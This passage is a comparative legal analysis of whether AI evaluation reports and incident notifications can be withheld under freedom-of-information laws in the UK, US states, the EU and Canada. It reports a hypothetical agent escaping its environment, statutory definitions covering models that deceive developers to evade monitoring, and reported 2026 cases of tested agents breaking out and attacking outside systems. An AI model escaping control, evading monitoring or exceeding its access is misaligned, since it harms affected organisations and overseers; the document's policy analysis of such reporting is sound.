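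The table assumes that the request arrives shortly before the model's release and that the developer has supported its objections with specific evidence. The US column omits classification and the law on cooperative research agreements.

| Part | Main harm from release | Likelihood | UK exemption that fits | US exemption that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Capability scores | Competitors change their launches or prices, and the developer loses sales | Moderate before the model's release, low afterwards | Section 43(2) | Exemption 4 for the developer's scores; probably none for the testers' |
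| (B) Test questions and methods | Later models learn the answers, and the testers lose a useful test | Fairly high if the questions and answers go online | Section 36; section 41 for the lent questions | Exemption 4 for the lent questions; no clear one for the rest |
| (C) Weaknesses found in safeguards | Criminals use the working method to harm other people | Low until the model's release, then significant until the developer fixes it | Sections 31 and 38 | No clear one, except for details the developer supplied |
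| (D) Technical details of the model | Competitors copy the developer's designs | High | Sections 41 and 43(2) | Exemption 4 |
| (E) The evaluators' conclusions | Customers and investors lose confidence in the developer | Moderate to high | Section 43(2), though the public interest probably favors release | None, except for details the developer supplied |

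## Incident notifications and laws that exempt them outright

Part (F) of the sample file is the developer's notice that an agent left its restricted environment and reached another company's server. If the developer sent the notice voluntarily to AISI or CAISI, officials handling a request for it would have to examine it sentence by sentence, as they would the testers' report. They might release the date and the fact that staff stopped the agent within three hours, but withhold the explanation of how it got out.

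California, New York and Illinois have each created a class exemption for incident reports that developers send to the state, so officials can withhold a whole report without showing that releasing any part of it would do harm. The EU's AI Act also protects developers' information, but less completely.

### California

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.13). Each report has four items, including the date and a brief description of the event.

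The definition is narrow. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, it covers four kinds of event:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and does harm. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
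3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer usually has 15 days to report an incident, but if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

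Subdivision (f) exempts three kinds of records from the California Public Records Act: incident reports, developers' assessments of risk from internal use, and reports by their safety staff under the law's whistleblower rules. The exemption has no harm test, public interest override or time limit. Without it, the state would have to rely on the act's other exemptions. The most general of these allows an agency to withhold a record only if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

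The state constitution requires the legislature to justify new limits on public access. Section 6 of SB 53 justifies the exemption on the grounds that these reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or compromise the response to an incident. An official could check whether a particular report poses either risk, and the word "may" implies that some reports will not contain such information. The finding does not mention candour or trade secrets.

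Exemptions in California's records act usually allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to, so the office might be able to publish an incident report. It has less discretion over reports on internal use, because it must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

Although incident reports are kept secret from the public, the office or the state's attorney general can send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the text from Counsel Stack. The sender must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but does not need the developer's permission.

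The main substitute for public access is an annual report to the legislature and the governor, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise the same four interests. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the State of California's register of agency reports.

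### New York and Illinois

New York's equivalent, section 1422 of its General Business Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the state's law with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The two states' laws have essentially the same four reporting items and definition of a critical safety incident.

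New York's deadline is much shorter: under the text in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after deciding that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the office must consider passing them to the attorney general. The law exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's access law, and a report remains exempt under that law when the office sends it to another government body.

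New York's annual reports start in 2028 and can include recommended changes to the law. The new office may be able to require more openness before then, because it can impose additional reporting or publication requirements on developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If it made developers publish some facts about each incident, the exemption would matter less.

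Illinois went further than either state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds five kinds of exempt record to the state's freedom-of-information statute. Three match California's. The other two relate to audits. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the audit report, but the unredacted report and the auditor's notes are exempt if the state obtains them.

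The Illinois list seems to contain a mistake. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30", but that section provides only that the act's duties add to those in other laws, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court might correct the error, but a requester could argue that the exemption for employees' reports covers nothing.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
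| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Exempt records | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, employees' reports | Incident reports, internal-use assessments | California's three, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |
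| First annual report due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate in all three states. If so, exempting mandatory AI incident reports from freedom-of-information law is becoming normal in the United States.

### The European Union

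Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines that vary with the severity of the incident, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain while applying the act, and in particular to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, the conduct of inspections and investigations, and public and national security. The article does not list documents that are always secret, so it is less of a class exemption than the American provisions.

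A request to the Commission for an incident report would fall under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access law. The regulation has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, both subject to a public interest override, and one for public security with no override. The AI Act does not say that Article 78, its confidentiality provision, takes precedence over the regulation. In earlier conflicts between the regulation and special secrecy rules, such as those for company mergers, the Court of Justice told the Commission to apply each law in a way compatible with the other.

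In *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau*, a 2010 case about government subsidies to a German glassmaker, the EU Court of Justice held that the European Commission could presume that releasing the documents in a subsidy investigation would harm that investigation, without examining each document. The law on subsidies did not give competitors a right to see the file, and a public right of access would have defeated that restriction. The Court later allowed similar presumptions for mergers, cartels and proceedings against member states. A requester can still try to show that a presumption does not apply to a particular document, or that an overriding public interest requires its release.

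It is unclear whether such a presumption would cover an AI incident report. The Commission's case would be strongest if it had opened an investigation and put the report in the file. A routine report looks more like the clinical study reports in the PTC case, which the EMA was free to examine individually. In a 2018 judgment in a case brought by the environmental group ClientEarth, the Court also said that institutions must interpret presumptions strictly because they are exceptions to the duty to examine each document.

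The access regulation does not bind national authorities, which follow their own countries' access laws. A 2018 ruling about a German financial regulator may indicate how Article 78 would affect them. Ewald Baumeister, an investor who had lost money in a fraud, asked the regulator for its files on the firm. EU law required financial regulators to keep confidential information secret, but the Court held that this covered only non-public information whose disclosure was likely to harm somebody's interests or the system of supervision. It also held that business secrets normally lose their protection after five years. If the Court read Article 78 the same way, its apparently absolute duty of secrecy would apply only where disclosure was likely to cause harm, and would normally end after about five years for business secrets.

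### The sample notification

Suppose the developer in the sample file sends part (F) to California's Office of Emergency Services. The agent reached another company's server, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The event would count as a critical safety incident only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nothing on the page indicates that it did, so the developer probably had no duty to report.

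This also makes the exemption uncertain. Subdivision (f) covers "a report of a critical safety incident" submitted under the section, and a requester could argue that a notice about a lesser event doesn't qualify. The office could answer that a developer that reports in good faith should not lose protection for being cautious. If the requester's argument succeeded, the exemption would be least reliable for borderline reports, which developers can most easily decide not to send.

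A similar problem affects the reports that California encourages on less advanced models. All four parts of the definition of a critical safety incident refer to "frontier" models, directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, an incident involving a weaker model could never qualify, so the encouragement would have no effect. A court would probably avoid that reading, but a cautious lawyer might not rely on the court doing so.

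If the agent had also concealed its actions from the developer's monitoring, the event would be more likely to qualify. Subdivision (f) would then cover the entire page, including the date and the three-hour response, even if releasing them could not hurt anyone. The public might eventually see the event counted in an annual total.

Reports from outsiders are exempt too, because California and New York let members of the public report incidents through the same channel and neither law limits the exemption to developers' reports. If the other company in part (F) reported what had happened to its server, a journalist could not use the records law to compel the report's release, though the company could publish its own copy.

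### Records outside the exemption

The state exemptions apply only to state access laws. If California sent an incident report to CAISI, it would normally become a federal agency record subject to FOIA. Exemption 3 would not protect it, because that exemption covers only secrecy required by federal statutes. CAISI would probably have to rely on Exemption 4. It could argue that the developer gave the information to California on the understanding that the state could withhold it, but it would still have to satisfy the foreseeable harm standard, which does not apply to California's office. New York's rule that transferred reports remain exempt also refers only to New York's access law. The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act might help, since it protects some information about cyber threats that companies share with agencies.

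Three other situations could leave a report, or a copy of it, outside the state exemptions:

- **An urgent warning.** California's 24-hour notice can go to the police or a federal authority instead of the Office of Emergency Services. Subdivision (f) mentions only incident reports submitted to the office, so another body would need a different exemption, such as one for police investigations.
- **A report sent to California's legislature.** The Public Records Act does not cover the legislature, which has its own open records law with its own exemptions.
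- **A federal substitute.** California's office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. The only report might then be in a federal agency's files. New York has the same arrangement, but requires developers to send its office a copy.

The same facts may appear in records that no law exempts from disclosure. If the agent in part (F) had copied personal data from the other company's server, California law might require that company to notify the people affected and, if more than 500 of them were in the state, to send a sample notice to the attorney general, who publishes such notices. Publicly traded companies must also disclose major cybersecurity incidents to investors. These documents might not show that an AI agent was responsible, but a reporter who compared them with the developer's public statements could infer a good deal about the incident.

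A requester could also ask for the state's own records. California's exemption covers incident reports but does not mention officials' emails, meeting notes or decisions about what to do next. The requester could argue that these are exempt only where they would reveal a report's contents. Illinois legislators expressly exempted the notes and "derivative documents" that auditors prepare, which shows that they knew how to cover other documents.

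The company whose server the agent reached probably has the best reason to want part (F). The developer named the company in the notice, but none of the three state laws requires anyone to tell it or gives it a special right to the report, and a company that never learns of the intrusion is unlikely to sue. If it does know about the incident, it can sue and ask the developer for its copy through the court's disclosure process, because an exemption from an access law does not by itself keep a document out of a lawsuit. It could not sue under the reporting laws, at least in New York and Illinois, which rule out private claims.

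In a similar EU case, the German energy company EnBW asked for the Commission's file on a cartel of equipment makers that it believed had overcharged it, so that it could claim compensation. The Commission refused, and in 2014 the Court of Justice upheld the refusal. The court held that a general wish for compensation is not an overriding public interest, and that an injured company must show why it needs particular documents.

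### How the OpenAI incidents became public

Whether a developer must report an incident depends on how the law defines one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law therefore produced no mandatory report, so there was no dispute about whether to release one.

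Much of what the public knows came from OpenAI. It published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and says it notified the affected organizations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). It also began to disclose other incidents voluntarily. Outside researchers found more, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Hugging Face was also free to speak, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" on television.

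California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and sued the company on 16 November. The state said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reported was more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. The complaint also alleges that agents accessed foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and that some gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

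No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. There is also little detail behind the figure of 80. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reported that Bonta said the company had not given detailed information about dozens of the incidents.

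The number of incidents became public because a state official had the power to demand answers and a reason to publish them. A class exemption might not have prevented this, because it limits what requesters can obtain, not what a prosecutor puts in a complaint. But if the 80 incidents had been critical safety incidents and OpenAI had reported them, a journalist could not have used California's records law to get the reports, and would have had to wait for a lawsuit or for an anonymized total in January 2027.

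The foreign health databases belong to other governments, which presumably have their own records of what happened. A request to one of those governments would fall under its own access law, if it has one, and California's exemption would not apply.

In August, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). If legislators lower the threshold for reporting but leave subdivision (f) unchanged, the state will learn about more incidents and more reports will be exempt from disclosure. Having a private way to report might also make developers less willing to publish their own accounts, though OpenAI's disclosures suggest that customers and the press can still push them to do so.

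### The arguments for class exemptions

A class exemption gives developers certainty that a report will be exempt from disclosure. An engineer who writes a notification does not know who will request it, what a rival might learn from it or how a court will later apply a harm test. Litigation can also take years, and the lawsuit over Sarepta's drug studies took more than five. With a class exemption, the company's lawyers can say on the day of the incident that the report will be exempt. They can be less certain about borderline events and reports that officials pass to federal agencies than about the serious incidents that the laws were written to cover.

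The best argument for exempting incident notifications is probably how quickly they must be filed. Within 72 hours a developer may not know how an agent escaped or which systems it reached, and its first account may be wrong. All three states let it file an amended report. Editing the first account for release would also take officials' time away from containing the incident. And a description of an open weakness could help an attacker, the danger the California legislature identified. These reasons support secrecy during an incident but weaken once it is over.

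Encouraging candour is a less convincing reason for these exemptions. Reporting is mandatory, so an exemption mainly affects how much a developer writes beyond the minimum. It also doesn't remove the developer's biggest fear, which is being sued. Reports can go to the attorney general, who can sue, and none of the three laws gives immunity to a developer that reports honestly. The evidence from aviation that fear discourages reporting is stronger for fear of punishment than for fear of publicity. An AI company worried about a lawsuit may therefore write a guarded notification even if journalists can't obtain it.

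### The arguments against them

The most obvious objection to these exemptions is that nobody weighs the public interest. If a report showed that a developer had ignored warnings about a model still on sale, a requester could not use that fact to obtain the report. The three laws do not forbid the state from warning the public itself, but officials would choose what to say, and no independent body could order them to release the report under these laws.

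The exemptions also never expire. California justifies secrecy as protecting public safety and the response to an incident. Ten years after an incident, the response will have ended and the model will almost certainly be obsolete, but the exemption will still apply. The EU's access regulation generally limits its exceptions to 30 years, and the *Baumeister* ruling treats most business secrets as outdated after five. State legislators could have ended the exemption a fixed time after each incident, with an extension for weaknesses that are still exploitable.

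A third objection is that outsiders cannot easily find out what the regulator does with the information it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a system that trusts companies to manage risks and lets government bodies verify their claims. It says California still needs to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. If the Office of Emergency Services received a serious report and took no action, a requester would have trouble proving it. The legislature could ask questions, but it sees the reports only if the office or the attorney general decides to send them, and the office also writes the annual summary.

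That summary is likely to contain little information. Only a few companies train models of this size, so a description detailed enough to be useful might identify the developer, which the office must avoid. If even the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, the first report may include very few incidents.

The laws already require officials to make the judgments a harm test involves. California's office must decide which facts would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity before it writes each annual report, and it must consider the same risks before it sends a report to another agency. It could do the same when a journalist asks for a two-year-old notification. This would take time, but the office would probably get few such requests because the laws cover so few developers.

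## Public interest overrides and laws that open safety data

Most of the access laws described so far have a public interest override, but the state exemptions for incident reports do not. Officials consider the override only after deciding that an exemption applies. The laws differ in what officials may weigh and how strong the case for release must be. Some laws require officials to release certain kinds of safety data without this weighing.

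### How the overrides compare

Under the UK test, officials can count almost any public benefit in favour of release, but against it they can count only the interest that the exemption protects. If AISI cited section 43(2), for example, it could weigh harm to the developer's business but not embarrassment to a minister. Under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, a similar balance generally applies when an authority refuses to say whether it holds information.

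In 2025 the UK Supreme Court made the test somewhat easier for authorities to meet. It decided in *Department for Business and Trade v Information Commissioner* that an authority relying on several exemptions can add together the public interests behind them. AISI could therefore combine the risks of crime and injury if it withheld a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards.

Australia calls exemptions of this kind "conditional". An agency must release a conditionally exempt document unless access would, on balance, be contrary to the public interest. In deciding this, the agency may not consider embarrassment to the government or the risk that readers will misunderstand the document. The exemption for business information is conditional, but the one for material obtained in confidence is not, so a developer would do better to rely on the confidentiality exemption.

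Canada's override, section 20(6) of the *Access to Information Act* (1985), is narrower. It applies only where disclosure serves public health, public safety or protection of the environment, and the benefit must "clearly" outweigh the harm to the company. It does not cover trade secrets. A finding that a model helps people build weapons would concern public safety, but a finding that it discriminates against job applicants might not.

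The Canadian provision says only that officials "may" release the information. In *Section 20(2), (5) and (6)* (2008), a now-withdrawn guide for its investigators, Canada's Office of the Information Commissioner argued that officials must release it once the balance favors release, but acknowledged that the government did not always agree. A case about a seaplane shows that officials must at least consider whether to release the information.

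A seaplane collided with a vessel in Vancouver in June 2024, and someone requested the records held by Transport Canada, the federal transport department. They included information that the airline Harbour Air had given by telephone, in confidence, soon after the collision. In *Transport Canada (Re), 2025 OIC 62* (2025), the Information Commissioner accepted that a few details, including the number of passengers, were exempt. The department had explained that secrecy encouraged companies to share information after accidents, but it had not shown that it had weighed the public interest against the harm to the airline. The Commissioner ordered it to do so, but did not require it to release those details.

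An AI developer's voluntary call to officials after an incident would raise the same issue. The harms that section 20(6) lists as reasons against disclosure are all harms to the company, such as financial loss or damage to its competitive position. They do not include the risk that disclosure would discourage companies from sharing information in future, though officials could consider that risk when they decide whether release would serve the public at all.

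Many Canadian requesters win before the public interest override becomes relevant. In *Air Canada and Air Canada Rouge v. Attorney General of Canada* (2018), Judge Michael Phelan held that the override, section 20(6), is relevant only once officials have found information exempt. The airlines had shown that releasing government safety inspection reports might do them some harm, but even their expert had not estimated how much. The exemption for "material" financial loss therefore did not apply, so section 20(6) was not relevant.

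| Law | What the public interest in release must do | Exemptions the override cannot defeat |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 2 | At least equal the interest in secrecy | Several "absolute" ones, including information provided in confidence |
| Australia, conditional exemptions | At least equal the interest in secrecy | Material obtained in confidence, trade secrets, national security |
| Canada, section 20(6) | Concern health, safety or the environment, and clearly outweigh the harm to the company | Trade secrets, and any exemption outside section 20 |
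| Ontario, section 23 | Be "compelling" and clearly outweigh the exemption's purpose | Law enforcement, national security |
| EU access regulation | Override the protected interest | Public security |
| US, Exemption 4 | No override exists | |

The EU's Court of Justice expects requesters to give specific reasons why there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and a general appeal to openness is not normally enough. This makes the EU test harder to meet than its wording suggests.

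Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has no public interest override, as the *Seife* and *Flyers Rights* cases showed. Courts do weigh the public interest under FOIA's privacy exemptions, because Congress limited those to "unwarranted" invasions of privacy, but Exemption 4 contains no comparable word.

### Nuclear safety reports

The clearest example of safety outweighing commercial harm comes from Ontario. A newspaper reporter asked Ontario Hydro, the province's publicly owned electricity company, for the latest evaluation of each of its nuclear plants. Teams of Hydro employees and outside experts had written these reports to show managers what needed to improve. Hydro argued that critical reports could worry the possible business partners it was negotiating with.

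In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Order P-1190* (1996), Assistant Commissioner Tom Mitchinson accepted that the exemption for a public body's economic interests applied. He still ordered Hydro to release all five reports, including two first drafts, because he found that the public interest in nuclear safety clearly outweighed Hydro's interest in making money. Hydro had also argued that its staff would be less blunt in future, but Mitchinson refused to withhold the results from "the very public whose concerns about nuclear safety the Program was designed to allay". A court upheld his order that December in *J.R. of P-1190* (1996).

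The reports described a public body's own plants, whereas an AI evaluation would describe a private company's model. But section 23 also covers private companies' confidential information, so the same reasoning could apply to that information.

The release also produced some evidence about the future-flow argument. Hydro later took part in reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, and somebody requested those reports too. WANO predicted that disclosure would make employees less candid and lead plants to withdraw from its reviews. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Order PO-1805* (2000), the adjudicator found no evidence that the 1996 release had had either effect.

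During the dispute, WANO responded by keeping all copies of its reports about one set of reactors, and of all future reports, at its Atlanta center, where Hydro's staff could read them. AI developers could similarly let government testers read design documents only on the developers' own systems. The testers would then have little to disclose except their notes.

Hydro and WANO cited a 1992 decision in which California's Public Utilities Commission, while reviewing long outages at a nuclear plant, kept an industry group's evaluations confidential. The commission had no quantitative evidence that publicity would make people less candid, but it decided that the benefits of secrecy outweighed those of disclosure, "especially in the case of a review which is not safety related". The Ontario adjudicator declined to follow the decision, partly because WANO's reports directly concerned safety. On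 that distinction, a test of whether an AI model can help with cyberattacks resembles WANO's reports, while a test of how reliably it does routine office work is closer to the Californian evaluations.

A public interest override cannot open safety data withheld under an exemption it does not cover, however strong the safety interest. An environmental group asked Ontario Power Generation, which took over Ontario Hydro's plants, for data from its nuclear risk assessments. During the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario told the company to reconsider its refusal, because the disaster underlined the need for informed public debate. The company refused again and later said that the Commissioner's office had upheld its decision.

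The group then asked for the two-page table of contents of an 88-page risk assessment. The company relied on security exemptions and argued that some subheadings could help a saboteur. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Order PO-3871* (2018) required the release of everything except the numbers that identified particular types of radioactive release and plant damage. The public interest override in section 23 does not cover the security exemptions, so even a strong public interest could not have required the release of those numbers. A government tester that wanted to withhold an AI evaluation would therefore have good reason to choose a security exemption over a commercial one.

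### Laws that open hazard data by rule

A public interest override leaves each disclosure decision to an official or a judge. But legislators have sometimes decided in advance that data about a hazard should be public, even if a company wants to keep it private.

Before selling a pesticide in the US, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which usually means submitting safety tests. Since 1978, federal law has made data on registered pesticides available to the public, including the purpose, methods and results of tests and the pesticide's effects on living things. The law generally keeps manufacturing processes and the identity of inert ingredients secret, unless release is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. It also limits access to companies' data for firms that sell pesticides abroad. This lets outsiders check the safety evidence without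 showing competitors how to make the product.

Monsanto, which said it had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, argued that the law took its property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property that the Constitution protects, but held that the company's claim depended on what the law had promised when it submitted the data. The statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets from October 1972 to September 1978, so Monsanto could seek compensation if the government disclosed data submitted in those years. It had no claim for data submitted later, because it knew the data could become public and chose to submit it in return for registration.

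If Congress passed a similar law for AI, the government might have to compensate developers for disclosing trade secrets they had already given CAISI under a promise of confidentiality. Disclosing later submissions would be much less legally risky if developers had clear notice beforehand. But in *Monsanto*, the Court treated registration as a benefit the company received in exchange for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Court refused to treat the right to sell ordinary produce as that kind of benefit, and described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. A developer forced to disclose trade secrets before selling a model would probably argue that software is closer to ordinary produce than to a hazardous substance.

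Similarly, under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers most industrial chemicals, companies generally cannot keep health and safety studies confidential once a chemical is on sale, or if it is subject to certain testing or notification requirements. This applies to a study's underlying data as well as its conclusions. Details that would reveal how a company makes a chemical, or the proportions of a mixture, stay secret. Most other confidentiality claims under the act expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

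Under EU law, the public interest in information about emissions into the environment overrides commercial confidentiality. The Court of Justice explained this rule in two cases on 23 November 2016. In *Bayer CropScience*, a Dutch bee-protection foundation wanted documents about products containing the insecticide imidacloprid. In *Commission v Stichting Greenpeace Nederland and PAN Europe*, campaigners wanted part of a file on the weedkiller glyphosate.

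The Court held that spraying a pesticide counts as an emission, so the rule is not limited to pollution from factories. It covers foreseeable emissions under realistic conditions of use, their effects, and the information people need to check official assessments of them. It does not extend to purely hypothetical emissions or to every piece of information with some connection to an emission, since a rule that broad would leave companies with almost no protection. The Court sent the *Greenpeace* case back to the General Court, which in 2018 upheld the refusal to release details such as how companies made glyphosate.

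### Whether an AI evaluation is "product testing"

Section 20(2) of Canada's Access to Information Act stops officials from using the business exemptions to withhold results of "product or environmental testing" done by or for a government body. This applies to more than chemicals, but companies' own test results can still be exempt. The rule probably reflects the idea that people should be able to learn what their government found about the products they use.

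Suppose that the testers in the sample file worked for a Canadian federal body. Five questions would decide whether section 20(2) applied to their results:

1. Is the model a product? Section 20 does not define the word, but a model that customers pay to use seems to qualify. The answer is less certain for an unreleased model, and doubtful for one that the developer never intends to sell.
2. Was the evaluation "testing"? In *Dekalb Canada Inc. v. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada* (2001), the Federal Court of Appeal held that government checks on the quality of a company's seeds were product testing. It pointed to a statute that authorized officials to test seeds, and Canada has no such statute for AI models. But section 20(2) does not require one, and counting how many of 90 tasks a model completes is testing in the ordinary sense. An improvised attempt to get past its refusals is a less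 obvious case.
3. Did the government do it, or somebody on its behalf? The testers' score of 71 qualifies, and so would a contractor's. The developer's own scores do not, even though they appear in the same report.
4. Was it a service for a fee? The rule does not cover testing that the government did as a paid service for somebody outside government. Neither CAISI nor AISI is known to charge developers. If a government testing body did, the fee could keep the results secret, and a developer might gladly pay it. Free access to a model would be hard to describe as a fee.
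5. Was it preliminary? Section 20(4) excludes preliminary tests done "for the purpose of developing methods of testing". A trial run to see whether new hacking tasks worked would fall outside the rule. An evaluation does not become preliminary merely because the model is unreleased. In practice the line may be hard to draw, since AI testers often revise their methods and could use one run for both purposes.

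No court seems to have applied section 20(2) to an AI model. It is probably best read as covering the testers' scores for a model that is on sale or about to be.

This would matter most when a developer could prove commercial harm. Canada's exemption for confidential information would not cover the testers' scores anyway, but its exemption for material financial loss can apply no matter who produced the information. Section 20(2) would prevent officials from using the financial loss exemption to withhold the scores, even with good evidence that release would reduce the developer's sales.

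Section 20(3) would also require officials to give the requester a written explanation of the test methods. They could probably describe the types of tasks and the scoring without releasing the test questions.

Other exemptions would still apply. Section 16 covers information that could help somebody commit a crime, so officials could withhold the working method in part (C). Results that CAISI or AISI had sent to Canada would not count as tests by or for a Canadian institution, and section 13 protects information that foreign governments provide in confidence.

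### The comparison with toxicity studies

The reasoning behind these laws' treatment of toxicity studies may also apply to AI evaluations. People who may be harmed by a chemical usually cannot test it themselves, and the company selling it has a reason to play down the danger. A toxicity study also tells competitors little about how to make the chemical, just as a score on a hacking test shows what a model can do but not how the developer built it. Chemical companies cannot keep a cancer study secret just because it would hurt sales. On that reasoning, AI developers should not be able to hide the conclusion in part (E) that a model would help a skilled attacker.

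Some details of an AI evaluation might be more likely than toxicity results to help someone cause harm. A finding that a weedkiller causes tumors in rats is of no use to a criminal, but anyone with access to a model could immediately use a published method for getting past its refusals. Data on lethal doses could help a poisoner, but the poisoner would still have to obtain the poison and reach each victim, whereas thousands of people could copy a published method in a day.

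There is good reason to withhold the working method, but not the whole report. Hazard laws already treat safety findings separately from product formulas, and a similar rule would make the testers' scores and conclusions public while keeping the model's design secret.

The comparison works less well for the test questions in part (B). US pesticide law opens the methods of a study as well as its results, and the EU rule is meant to let people check official assessments. Outsiders cannot fully check a score of 71 out of 90 without seeing the questions, but publishing them could spoil the test for later models, which might learn the answers. Publishing a toxicology study does not create this problem. Testers could release questions they no longer use, or let independent scientists examine the current ones in confidence. Either would allow some checking, though less than the chemical laws do.

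The chemical laws also apply to companies that need something from the government or have already put a product on the market. A pesticide company submits its data because it cannot sell the product otherwise, and its competitors face the same rule. An AI developer that did not want its results published could decline the next voluntary test. A rule like the one for pesticides would therefore work best if testing were compulsory, and it could make the results public when the model went on sale.

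## National security exemptions and the lawsuit over US model review

A public body needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage, so a security exemption can be enough regardless of who supplied the information or whether its release would hurt a company. If officials have properly classified a report on an AI model, a court need not decide whether the testers' scores came from the developer, and the developer's consent would not make the report public. Security exemptions matter most for the testers' own findings, because the exemptions for supplied information mostly don't cover them.

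### Classified information in the United States

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. The 2009 order sets three classification levels based on the harm officials could reasonably expect from release: "damage" for confidential information, "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret.

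Exemption 1 therefore has its own harm test, but judges apply it leniently. Although they may read the documents and decide the question afresh, the D.C. Circuit gives substantial weight to an agency's sworn statements about security and generally accepts a prediction of harm that is "logical or plausible". The drug companies in the EU cases faced a stricter standard.

The 2009 order applies to information the government produces or controls, so it could cover CAISI's own findings. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security. Officials may not classify something to hide a mistake or restrain competition.

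In the sample file, the working method for getting past the model's refusals in part (C) is the most likely candidate for classification, if it would help somebody attack a power grid or build a weapon. But classifying it could make the weakness harder to fix, because the developer's engineers need the method and those without a security clearance generally couldn't see it. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) raises a similar worry that a model's own developers may not learn the results of the government's classified tests.

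### Secrecy under other statutes

Exemption 3 applies only if the federal statute requiring secrecy either leaves officials no discretion or sets particular criteria for withholding. A statute passed since late 2009 must also refer expressly to the exemption. The agency has to show only that the statute qualifies and covers the information, not that disclosure would cause foreseeable harm.

A 1959 law protects information about the activities of the National Security Agency (NSA), even if it is unclassified. In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers in China had attacked it, and newspapers then reported that it was working with the NSA. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked for the agency's communications with Google. The NSA refused to say whether it had any.

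In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012), the D.C. Circuit upheld the NSA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had the records. It reasoned that either answer could reveal whether the NSA saw a weakness in Google's products as a threat to government systems. EPIC argued that unsolicited messages from Google were not NSA activity. The court replied that companies might hesitate to contact the agency if their approaches could become public. It accepted this future-flow argument without evidence about any particular company.

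The NSA now helps evaluate AI models, so this law might exempt a record of the agency's work on a model even if nobody had classified it. The same record written by CAISI alone would not have that protection.

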